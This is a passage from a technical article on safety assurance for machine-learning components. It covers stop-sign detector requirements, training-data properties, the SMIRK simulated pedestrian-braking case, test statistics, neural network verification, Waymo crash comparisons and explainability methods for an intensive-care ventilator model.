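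Location is also a problem, because SR3 is specified in metres and IoU compares areas in an image. Paterson and colleagues propose to show that any box that fails on overlap also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The safety case needs the converse, that every box that passes on overlap is within the limit. For example, a correctly centred box that is 10% too narrow and 10% too short has an IoU of 0.81, which passes comfortably. If the car judges a sign's distance from its apparent size, that box would place a sign at 80 metres almost 9 metres too far away.

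Precision depends on how common stop signs are in the test set as well as on the detector. A detector that only just meets the limits in SR1 and SR2 has a precision of about 99% if half of the test frames contain a stop sign, but about 9% on a road where one frame in 1,000 contains one.

Hawkins and colleagues warned in 2021 that relying too much on one measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways. Their example, a pedestrian detector, has separate requirements for identifying people (an accuracy of at least 0.93) and for locating them (within 5 pixels). The stop-sign detector could likewise have separate limits for recall, false detections per frame and position error in metres. The 2025 article lists how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

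Standard scores also treat all errors alike. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, describe two inaccurate boxes around a truck ahead of a car. Both have the same IoU, but one places the truck farther away than it is, which makes a collision more likely. Their alternative measure rewards boxes that cover the whole object and do not overestimate its distance. In simulated driving, models' collision rates correlated more strongly with a combination of this measure and a standard benchmark score (absolute correlation 0.925) than with mean average precision (0.699). They designed the measure they were testing, so other teams should repeat the comparison. Even so, a correlation of 0.699 is too weak for mean average precision to stand in for a safety requirement.

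### Fifty-seven frames of one sign

At 50 km/h, the car covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds. A camera that takes 10 frames a second captures the sign in about 57 frames during that time, and SR1 allows the detector to miss it in 5% of them, or about three. Two hypothetical detectors, each tested on 1,000 approaches to a stop sign, illustrate what the 95% figure does not specify.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
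|---|---|---|
| Signs missed in two or three frames | 1,000 | 0 |
| Signs missed in all 57 frames | 0 | 50 |
| Signs never missed | 0 | 950 |
| Total frames missed | 2,850 of 57,000 | 2,850 of 57,000 |
| Detection rate per frame | 95% | 95% |

With detector A, the car has more than 50 good frames of every sign, but with detector B it drives through one stop sign in 20. A test that pools all the frames gives both detectors the same result. Average precision also pools the frames, so if B raised no false alarms, it would score 0.95 and pass MLR1. A strict reader could still reject B, because SR1 refers to "any stop sign" and the 95% could therefore apply to each sign separately.

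The two detectors differ in whether their misses are independent. If each frame had a 5% chance of a miss, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign in all 57 would be less than 1 in 10⁷⁴. Real misses often have a cause that persists from frame to frame, such as faded paint or a branch across the sign.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) uses real test data to analyse a similar problem, in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle. The car's tracking software remembers a detected vehicle until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. In the worst case, five more misses interrupt the braking for long enough to cause a crash. A dangerous lapse therefore requires at least 14 misses in an approach of at most 55 frames. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in about 5% of test frames. After allowing for sampling error, Salay and colleagues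 estimated that the chance of 14 or more misses in an approach was no more than about 1 in 10,000.

They obtained that figure by assuming that misses are independent. They point out that this assumption suits typical cars, but that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one car in 1,000 were unusual enough for the detector to miss it throughout, the chance of a dangerous lapse would be more than ten times their estimate.

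To exclude detector B, the developer needs a further requirement about whole approaches, such as "In each listed condition, the car shall confirm a stop sign before it is 50 metres away, in all but one in N approaches." The 50-metre limit depends on the car's braking distance. The car in Salay and colleagues' study brakes comfortably at 2.01 m/s², so it would need 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The detector therefore has the first 30 metres, or about 21 frames, to produce enough detections for the decision software to act. N comes from the acceptable probability of missing one sign. The engineers included this probability in their original derivation but lost it when they converted it into a percentage of frames.

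Testers would then have to count approaches rather than frames, so 57,000 frames from 1,000 approaches would count as only 1,000 trials. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) shows that engineers can also write requirements over several frames in a formal logic. One example requires that a car driving towards the vehicle in the current frame also be present in the previous one.

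The words "in each listed condition" matter because averages can hide a dangerous condition. If 2% of the test images show thick fog and the detector misses every sign in them, its overall detection rate falls by only about two percentage points. MLR2 is unclear about whether the model must reach 0.90 in fog or only on average across all conditions. Averaging over classes has a similar effect. A detector for 43 kinds of road sign could have an average precision of 0.92 for 42 of them and 0.30 for stop signs, and its mean would still be about 0.91. MLR1 avoids this by naming a single class, stop signs.

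### Data as part of the specification

None of these requirements defines what a stop sign looks like, so the labelled images have to supply that part of the specification, as with the packing hall camera. For example, one data requirement is that annotators draw each box around the entire sign, even where something hides part of it. This rule determines what "in its correct location" means for a sign half behind a branch. If annotators box only the visible half, the model will learn to do the same.

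Hawkins and colleagues note that developers often see leaving requirements implicit in the data as an advantage of machine learning. The researchers consider this a serious problem for rare events such as accidents, because developers must still show that the system controls the risk. AMLAS therefore requires developers to write down data requirements, which give reviewers something to check.

The stage 3 argument has two parts. The developer first argues that the data requirements are sufficient to make a satisfactory model possible, though not guaranteed, since training may still go wrong. The developer then argues that the data meet those requirements, using the results of checks on the data and a log of decisions about how the team collected, processed and supplemented them.

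AMLAS calls for three separate data sets. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to compare candidate models. The third, the verification data, is for the final check, and the people who collect it look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They must keep this data hidden from the developers, who could otherwise find a model that handles those particular images without fixing the general fault.

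### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

The data requirements cover four properties, which AMLAS takes from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019).

Data are relevant if they match the model's operating environment and equipment. For the stop-sign detector, the images must be representative of those from the car's own camera and contain only signs found on UK roads. In the example, the images come from Germany and from a different camera. To show that the images are relevant, the developers say that the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution, and that they will remove images of signs that do not apply in the UK. They do not mention that Germans drive on the right, which puts most roadside signs in the images on the opposite side of the road from where they would be in the UK.

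Data leakage can also make data irrelevant. It occurs when the training data include information that the system will not have in use. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of patient identifiers, which may have distinctive values for patients who have already been diagnosed. A model can then score well by recognising the identifiers, without learning anything about the disease. An unexpectedly strong correlation between one feature and the answer can be a sign of leakage.

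Information can also leak between training and test sets. If a developer randomly divides the 57 frames of each stop sign between the two sets, almost every test frame will have a near-copy in the training set, and the results will be a poor guide to how the detector handles new signs. Dividing the data by location avoids this.

Completeness means that the data cover the operating domain, including combinations of conditions. The stop-sign data must include every viable combination of the features in MLR2. The evidence is a table recording the conditions in each image, and in the example it showed too few images with heavy rain. The team filled the gap with synthetic images, which help only if the simulated rain affects the model as real rain does. According to Ashmore and colleagues, showing that synthetic data suit the real world is an open challenge.

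Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations of 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion. A systematic check might reveal that no image shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The developer must then explain why the gap does not make the system unsafe.

A shortage of data can account for most of an estimated risk. Salay and colleagues analysed crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, separately from the rest. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 4.5% of crowded frames and 5.2% of the others. But the test included only 67 crowded frames, against 1,479 others, so the allowance for sampling error raised the crowded figure to 11%. As a result, crowded scenes accounted for almost 90% of the estimated risk of a dangerous lapse, although they made up only about 4% of all scenes. Collecting more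 crowded images could lower the estimate without any change to the detector.

In medicine, the missing cases are often rare forms of a disease. England's National Health Service warns in its *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) that a high overall score is unlikely to hold for rare conditions if the data contain too few examples of them.

Accuracy concerns errors in measurements and labels. The evidence for the stop-sign data is that the annotators were trained and someone checked a random sample of their boxes. Such checks catch carelessness, but annotators can also disagree about what a label means. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled eye images, first by majority vote and then by resolving their disagreements.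 The same model's errors fell by 30% with the second set of labels, so some of its apparent mistakes came from the labelling.

Balance concerns how many samples of each class or feature the data contain. In the stop-sign example, the data must have equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code. The developers discarded some of the plentiful speed-limit signs. They had too few of some wildlife warning signs, so they merged these into one class, and the detector can no longer distinguish one wildlife warning from another. This loss may be harmless, but it departs from the original requirement, and the developers should justify it in the assurance case.

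A dataset with balanced classes can still underrepresent some groups of people. Hawkins and colleagues describe a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men, although hospitals would use it for women too. The NHS guidance notes that none of the four properties explicitly mentions bias, and it asks developers to consider bias under each of them. It also cautions against assuming that a hospital's own historical records are unbiased, since changes in equipment, staff and patients have affected them.

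### Conditions that nobody listed

One objection is that nobody can write a complete list of conditions for an open environment such as a public road. York's 2021 road-sign example includes snow but not glare or damaged signs, while its 2025 list includes glare and damage but not snow. Both are only illustrations, but developers of real systems also rely on expert judgement to decide what to include. Hawkins and colleagues accept that even a credible set of concrete safety requirements, let alone a complete one, is very hard to write for an open environment.

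One reply is to search more systematically. Salay and colleagues recommend CV-HAZOP, in which analysts model each step of a computer vision process and use a fixed set of guide words, such as "less" or "no", to think of ways to disturb it. Ashmore and colleagues add that developers should consider system failures, such as a cracked lens, as well as environmental problems, such as a fly on the lens. They also suggest looking for large regions of possible inputs that contain no training samples. In service, the system should detect when an input comes from the middle of such a region, because its training did not cover that input.

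Salay and colleagues also include a separate claim in their argument for crashes that none of the listed hazards covers:

P(crash caused by misperception) ≤ γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₙ + γ_res

Each of γ_1 to γ_n limits the risk from one listed hazard, and γ_res limits the risk from everything else. A reviewer would therefore notice if a developer left unlisted hazards out of the total. Finding a value for γ_res is harder. They suggest starting from a US catalogue of the situations that precede crashes, which covers all but 0.6% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human drivers' crashes apply to automated cars. That is a large assumption, because a detector can fail on things that would not trouble a person, such as an oddly shaped vehicle in broad daylight. The 0.6% is also a share of past crashes, so it cannot by itself give the probability that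 a new car will crash.

In practice, AMLAS allows incomplete data, but developers must identify and justify the gaps. Nobody can safely collect images of a young child running in front of a fast car, for example, so a developer may have to use simulation or rely on another safeguard. Developers can also narrow the claim, as in the wildfire case. If the stop-sign data contain no snow, they can exclude snow from the operating domain and address it under the separate claim about conditions outside that domain.

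Some conditions will become apparent only in service. Paterson and colleagues report that applying AMLAS to a decision-support system for prostate cancer revealed a hazard that the design stages had missed, in which the system correctly identified a sample as positive but marked too little of the tissue, so the team reopened the hazard analysis. Discovering conditions this way is easier to accept when a clinician makes the final diagnosis than on the road, where a collision may be the first evidence of an unlisted condition.

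## Testing, proof and operating experience as evidence

Stages 4 to 6 of AMLAS (learning, verification and deployment) supply the evidence that a model meets its requirements. Companies rarely publish this evidence in full. A Swedish group of researchers and companies did so for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the whole safety case for the system's learned component.

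### The SMIRK braking system

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator called ESI Pro-SiVIC. A simulated radar tracks objects ahead of the car and estimates the time to collision. When this falls below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If the network detects one, a runtime monitor checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few rules check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

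The operating domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

All the images come from the simulator. The team took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and had each one cross or walk along the road in 616 ways. In another 100 scenarios, a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossed the road instead. The developers trained the model on three of the figures and the cylinder. They used two more figures for internal tests. The final verification used the remaining three, a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker, none of whom the model had seen before.

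Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated a missed pedestrian as easier to control because the driver can still brake, but can do nothing about sudden ghost braking. SMIRK therefore does not brake when the monitor rejects a detection, so the safety case relies on an attentive driver.

### Choosing and verifying the model

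The detector is YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf network with about 7.5 million parameters. Training produces many versions of a network, and developers use a score to choose between them. YOLOv5's default score weights how tightly the boxes fit most heavily. Borg and colleagues instead used only average precision at an IoU of 0.5, partly because a simpler measure is easier to explain to a reviewer. They then set the confidence cut-off at 0.448 to keep false detections on the development data within the required limit. The cut-off trades missed pedestrians against false alarms, so choosing it was a safety decision, and stage 4 requires developers to record their reasons for such decisions.

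For stage 5, engineers who had taken no part in the development tested the model on 208,884 images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
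| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row includes images without a pedestrian, so it cannot reach 100%. The detector alone fails the third requirement, which is why SMIRK needs the monitor. With the monitor, it fails the fourth. Borg and colleagues still conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, because they apply a limit of 3% to the fourth in their results. The original requirement is that 99% of sequences must pass, and a reviewer would notice the discrepancy only by tracing the result back to it.

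### The monitor and the construction worker

SMIRK's monitor is an out-of-distribution detector that flags inputs unlike the training data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder usually rebuilds objects less accurately when they differ from those it was trained on. If the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the detection.

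It rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification data, but it also rejected pedestrians. The results by subgroup, at all distances, show which ones:

| Pedestrian | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Boy | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

Borg and colleagues identify children as the subgroup with the weakest results, because a distant child occupies only a few pixels. Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the required range. Of the misses the monitor added, 92% were of the construction worker, who appears in the published results under "males" because he is the only man in the verification data. The monitor probably rejected him because of his work clothes, since the figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes.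 This matters on real roads, where construction workers are among the people most likely to be standing in the carriageway.

The object detector had recognised the worker almost every time. An out-of-distribution monitor measures how unfamiliar an input is, not whether the model is wrong about it. SMIRK's design also makes a wrong rejection serious, because once the monitor has rejected an object, it stays rejected whatever later images show.

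The monitor is unreliable at close range, so it checks only objects at least 10 metres away. An early version examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not pick out the geometric shapes. The final version examines only the area around the detected object. A system for real roads would probably need both kinds of check.

Pedestrians at the edge of the image were also difficult to detect. The detector alone missed 16% of them, and the detector and monitor together missed 22%.

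### Testing the installed component

Stage 6 tests the component inside the complete system. For pedestrians, Borg and colleagues identified 2,430 combinations of starting point, distance, appearance, speed and direction. They ran 25 of them, chosen to include every pair of values at least once, and repeated these with random changes of up to 10%. They tested geometric shapes in the same way. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and never for a shape.

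The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 original scenarios. In one, a woman 20 metres away ran towards the car, and it struck her at almost its full speed of 58 km/h. The component had detected her at the first opportunity, but the car had too little room to stop.

Moving a model to the vehicle's computer can also change its behaviour. In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, the vehicle needs a lighter software library, which stores the model's parameters at lower precision. The verification results for the original model may not hold for this version, so the engineers repeat the tests on the vehicle's hardware. AMLAS requires engineers to repeat this stage after every update.

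### When to believe a simulator

AMLAS calls for developers to show that the test platform is representative of the operational one. This is trivial for SMIRK because both platforms are the same simulator, but it would be one of the hardest claims to support in a safety case for a real car.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation differs from a real road in several ways. Scenes contain only scripted objects, so the detector never has to ignore a litter bin or a signpost. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and all the geometric shapes share a different, very simple one. Earlier work by members of the team also found that similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two different simulators, in which case at least one simulator must misrepresent the real car.

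Engineers usually assess a simulator's credibility by running the same scenario on a test track and in the simulator and comparing the results. They need to compare the quantities that the safety claim depends on. Close agreement on stopping distance supports the simulator's model of the brakes, but not the realism of its images. Agreement at noon is only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate at dusk.

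The simulator's error also has to be smaller than the safety margin. In one SMIRK scenario, the car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian without hitting him. If the simulated stopping distances could be wrong by 2 metres, that result would not show whether a real car would have stopped in time.

Simulation is better for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur. Engineers can check a simulated failure on a test track, but a long simulated run without failures may only mean that the simulator did not model whatever would have caused one.

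### How many tests are enough?

A test result supports a claim about one version of a system, for the kind of inputs the testers used, at a stated level of confidence. Suppose the packing hall's camera may miss at most one boundary crossing in 10,000. Testers send people across the boundary n times, and the camera detects all of them. If the true probability of a miss is p and the crossings are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers find the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

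(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. The result is known as the rule of three, under which n failure-free trials support a failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. The camera would therefore need about 30,000 crossings without a miss. At one a minute for eight hours a day, this would take 63 days. If the camera missed one person during the test, the testers would need about 47,000 crossings in total.

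If the camera's true miss rate were one in 10,000 or worse, at most 5% of such test campaigns would end without a miss. The 95% therefore describes the test method, not the probability that this particular camera is good enough.

Small samples support only very weak claims. SMIRK braked for the construction worker in all four of the original scenarios that included him. Even if those had been random trials, four successes would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 53%.

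Testing alone cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Aviation regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Aircraft designers instead combine less demanding failure rates for independent parts, and rely on rigorous development for software. Neither approach transfers easily to a learned component, because its failures may not be independent of those of the system monitoring it, and much of the traditional development rigour does not apply to it.

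### Three assumptions behind the rule

The rule assumes that the trials represent actual use. AMLAS verification data deliberately over-represent difficult cases, so the failure rate on them is not the failure rate in service. To estimate that rate, a developer needs a second set of tests in which conditions occur in the same proportions as in service. In the packing hall, 30,000 crossings by the same five employees would provide little evidence of how the system handles a visitor in a long coat.

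The trials must also be independent. SMIRK's verification images of pedestrians come from 1,848 scenarios but show only three different human figures. The sample size is therefore closer to three than to 200,000 for testing whether SMIRK recognises people whose appearance is new to it.

Finally, the system must stay the same. If the camera misses someone on crossing 20,000 and the developers retrain it, the earlier crossings were tests of a different model. Retesting on the same recorded images does not solve the problem once the developers have seen them. The surroundings can also change, for example if the plant issues new overalls.

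### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The rule of three ignores everything engineers knew before the tests. Bayesian methods let them include it by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating these probabilities as results come in. The difficulty is that nobody can justify a complete set of starting probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The engineers state only their confidence θ, before testing, that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with that statement. After n trials without failure, their confidence that the rate is no higher than the required limit b is at least:

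θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For the camera, b is one in 10,000. Suppose the engineers aimed for one in 100,000. The number of failure-free crossings they need for 95% confidence depends heavily on how sure they were at the start:

| Confidence before testing that the camera met the target | Failure-free crossings needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 10% | about 57,100 |

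Strong earlier evidence removes the need for most of the testing, but with weak evidence engineers need more tests than the rule of three suggests. They therefore have to justify the figure of 90% using the arguments about requirements, data and training. This would be hard, because there is little historical record of how often a good development process produces a learned component that meets such a target. Even 90% confidence would not make aviation's target testable, since engineers who were 90% sure of a failure rate below one in 10 billion hours would still need about 830 million failure-free hours to support a rate of one in a billion.

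### Proving properties of a neural network

Tests check individual inputs, whereas formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a property holds for every input in a defined region. The property most commonly verified is local robustness, which for a model h and an image x means that h(x′) = h(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from that in x by more than a small amount ε.

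To prove such a property, a program calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit in the network could produce. If the final range excludes every wrong output, the property holds. If the range is too wide to tell, the program divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again. It stops when it has proved the property, found a counterexample or run out of time. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units, so large networks are difficult to verify.

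The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft whether and how sharply to turn. Its original design stored the advice in a very large table, and researchers compressed it into 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 hidden units, about 13,000 parameters, and five inputs describing the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. In 2017, a team at Stanford University proved some safety properties of these networks and found counterexamples to others. One property was that the network never indicates that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead, approaching, and within a given range of distances. A proof of this property covers every combination of inputs in that region, which no number of tests could do.

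ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its networks are small and engineers can describe a dangerous situation with a few physical quantities. SMIRK's detector, however, has more than 500 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, and nobody can define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. A proof of local robustness shows that slight changes in pixel values will not make the detector miss a standing person in a particular image. It does not cover an image of the same person kneeling, because the pixel values differ far more. Borg and colleagues relied on testing because they considered formal methods too immature for a network like theirs.

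The tools have improved since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which seven tools attempted up to 25 sets of problems. The problems still included ACAS Xu, alongside much larger networks such as VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Feasibility depends on the size of the input region as well as the size of the network. One tool also had a method that handles large networks better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem, and Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the methods did not scale to many networks used in industry.

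Verification programs can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so a tool that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it.

Engineers can make proofs more relevant by choosing more meaningful regions. Paterson and colleagues suggest modelling fog with a single number for its density, then finding the density at which the stop-sign detector no longer meets its requirement. In their illustration, this happens at 0.5. The developer must then show that fog in the operating domain stays below that density, and that the modelled fog affects an image as real fog does. The second claim needs the same kind of evidence that a simulator needs.

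### Crash records of driverless fleets

Driverless taxis now provide large-scale evidence from actual use. Waymo, which operates them in several US cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crash rates with those of people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
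|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo weights the human figures toward the districts where it drives most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

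The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. If we allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, although its size is uncertain.

These are a company's figures about its own product, but other evidence supports them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, describes the method and applies it to the first 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made an independent comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo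 miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By this measure, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a 68% reduction (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, based on only two crashes there. Results for particular kinds of crash were also uncertain. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, and the interval ran from 62% below the human rate to more than three times the human rate. Waymo's own data now cover over five times as many miles and show 86% fewer crashes that injure cyclists.

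Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a system safe. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is easier than matching a careful driver. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they studied were empty, so there were fewer people who could be hurt. Waymo replies that empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries. The findings do not extend to other companies, since only Waymo published the mileage needed for the comparison.

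Fatal crashes are too rare so far for a firm comparison with human drivers, who were involved in one per 45 million miles in the data of Teoh and colleagues. To show a lower rate at 95% confidence, a fleet would need about 136 million miles with no fatal crashes, or about 286 million with two, whoever caused them. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small. It relies partly on simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from one area of Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The credibility of this evidence depends on the simulator.

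### After a software update

Most of this evidence can exist only after a company has put driverless cars on the road, so the decision to release them has to rest on other grounds. Waymo states that it makes that decision through its safety case and uses crash data as a later check. Independent checks take even longer. The IIHS study appeared in July 2026 and covered crashes up to December 2024.

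Waymo's safety figures combine many software releases, because dividing the miles between them would leave too few for a reliable comparison. The company defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research, and it is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's overall effect. However, the combined figures are weaker evidence about the newest release. If an update introduced a fault, every car that received it would have that fault, but after years of good results it might not show in the average.

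By the rule of three, a company would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show, from a new release's own record alone, that it has fewer such crashes than human drivers. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and its fleet drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the whole fleet would have to use the new release for nearly four weeks. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about eight months without one.

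In practice, a developer would argue that much of the evidence for the old release still applies because the new one differs only in certain ways. The developer can support this by running both versions on the same recorded situations and examining every case in which they behave differently. For a learned component, the comparison must also cover situations the update was not meant to improve, because retraining can change the model's behaviour anywhere.

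## Explanations as evidence about a model

Tests show how often a model is right in the conditions tested, but not why, and the reason affects whether it will be right in other conditions. If the packing hall's camera recognises people by their shape, it should also recognise a visitor in a long coat, but if it relies on the colour of their overalls, it may not. An explanation is a human-readable account of why a model gave an output or how it behaves in general, and some developers hope to use explanations as evidence in a safety case. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists explainability among seven main challenges for certifying machine learning in aircraft, trains and cars.

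### One patient, five kinds of explanation

A small invented model shows how the main methods work. It scores whether an intensive care patient is ready to come off a ventilator, using three yes-or-no facts: whether the patient is alert (A), needs little extra oxygen (O) and has passed a trial of breathing unaided (T). Each fact counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

score = 10 + 20A + 10O + 40AT

The model recommends removing the ventilator at a score of 50 or more. The last term means passing the trial counts only if the patient is alert. A patient with all three facts in her favour scores 80, and a patient with none scores 10.

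Feature importance methods divide the 70 points among the three facts. The simplest way is to remove one fact at a time. The patient's score falls by 60 if she is not alert, by 40 if she has not passed the trial and by 10 if she needs more oxygen. These figures add up to 110 because the 40 points that depend on both alertness and the trial are counted twice. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, avoid this double counting. The analyst starts with none of the facts, adds them in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. The trial adds 40 if alertness is already there and nothing otherwise, so its average is 20. Alertness averages 40 and low oxygen need averages 10, so the three averages add up to 70.

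Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of features, and 25 features have more than 33 million combinations. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes two popular methods that avoid this calculation. SHAP estimates the Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of a single input.

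A saliency map applies the same idea to the pixels of an image. The basic version calculates the gradient ∂S/∂x, which is how fast the score S for a class would change with a slight change in each pixel x, and displays the results as a heat map. A refinement called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image x̄ to the real one:

(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

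A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would alter the output. For example, if the patient who scores 80 had not passed the trial, she would score 40 and stay on the ventilator. Needing more oxygen would not by itself keep her on the ventilator, since she would still score 70.

Example-based explanations point to other cases. Influential instances are the training cases that most affected a prediction, and prototypes are typical cases that represent many similar ones.

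Finally, some models are readable by design. The formula above is itself the model, so it needs no separate explanation. Linear regression and decision trees are also readable by design, although they too become hard to read with many features.

A local explanation covers a single output, while a global explanation describes the whole model, for example by averaging each feature's importance over thousands of patients.

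### Who needs an explanation, and when

McDermid and colleagues match explanation methods to the people who might use them. Ward and Habli (2020) match the methods to the stages of development in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*. Four audiences matter most to a safety case.

| Audience | Question | Timing | Suitable explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the model get these cases wrong? | During development | Influential training cases, feature importance |
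| Assessor | Does the model rely on acceptable factors? | Before approval | Global feature importance, a readable model |
| Operator, such as a clinician | Should I act on this output? | Alongside the output | Local feature importance, counterfactuals |
| Accident investigator | Why did the model give this output, and what would have changed it? | After the event | Local and global explanations |

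An explanation that suits one audience can be useless to another. McDermid and colleagues doubt that a driver could make use of explanations while the car is moving, but an investigator could study them after a crash. The developer would need to have kept the camera images and the exact version of the model, because an explanation of an updated model may not apply to the version running at the time. The evidence below mainly concerns developers and assessors, because whether explanations help operators reject wrong outputs is a question about human oversight.

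### Weaning patients from a ventilator

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) gives a real version of the invented example. Removing a patient's breathing tube too early can mean it has to be reinserted urgently, and removing it too late prolongs discomfort and the risk of pneumonia. The researchers trained a convolutional neural network on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records, to predict from 25 features whether a patient would be ready to have the tube removed within the next hour. The safety requirement was that the prediction be timely.

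The team chose the network for its performance, which they measured with the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen ready patient above a randomly chosen patient who is not ready. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. The network is harder for people to understand than the other two models, so the team needed separate methods to explain it, and used three.

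First, they looked for influential instances. Some patients in the records had needed the tube again within 48 hours, possibly because staff had removed it too soon. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained with them wrongly predicted that she or he was ready. To find the training cases responsible, the team calculated an influence for each one:

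influence of z on the test case = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

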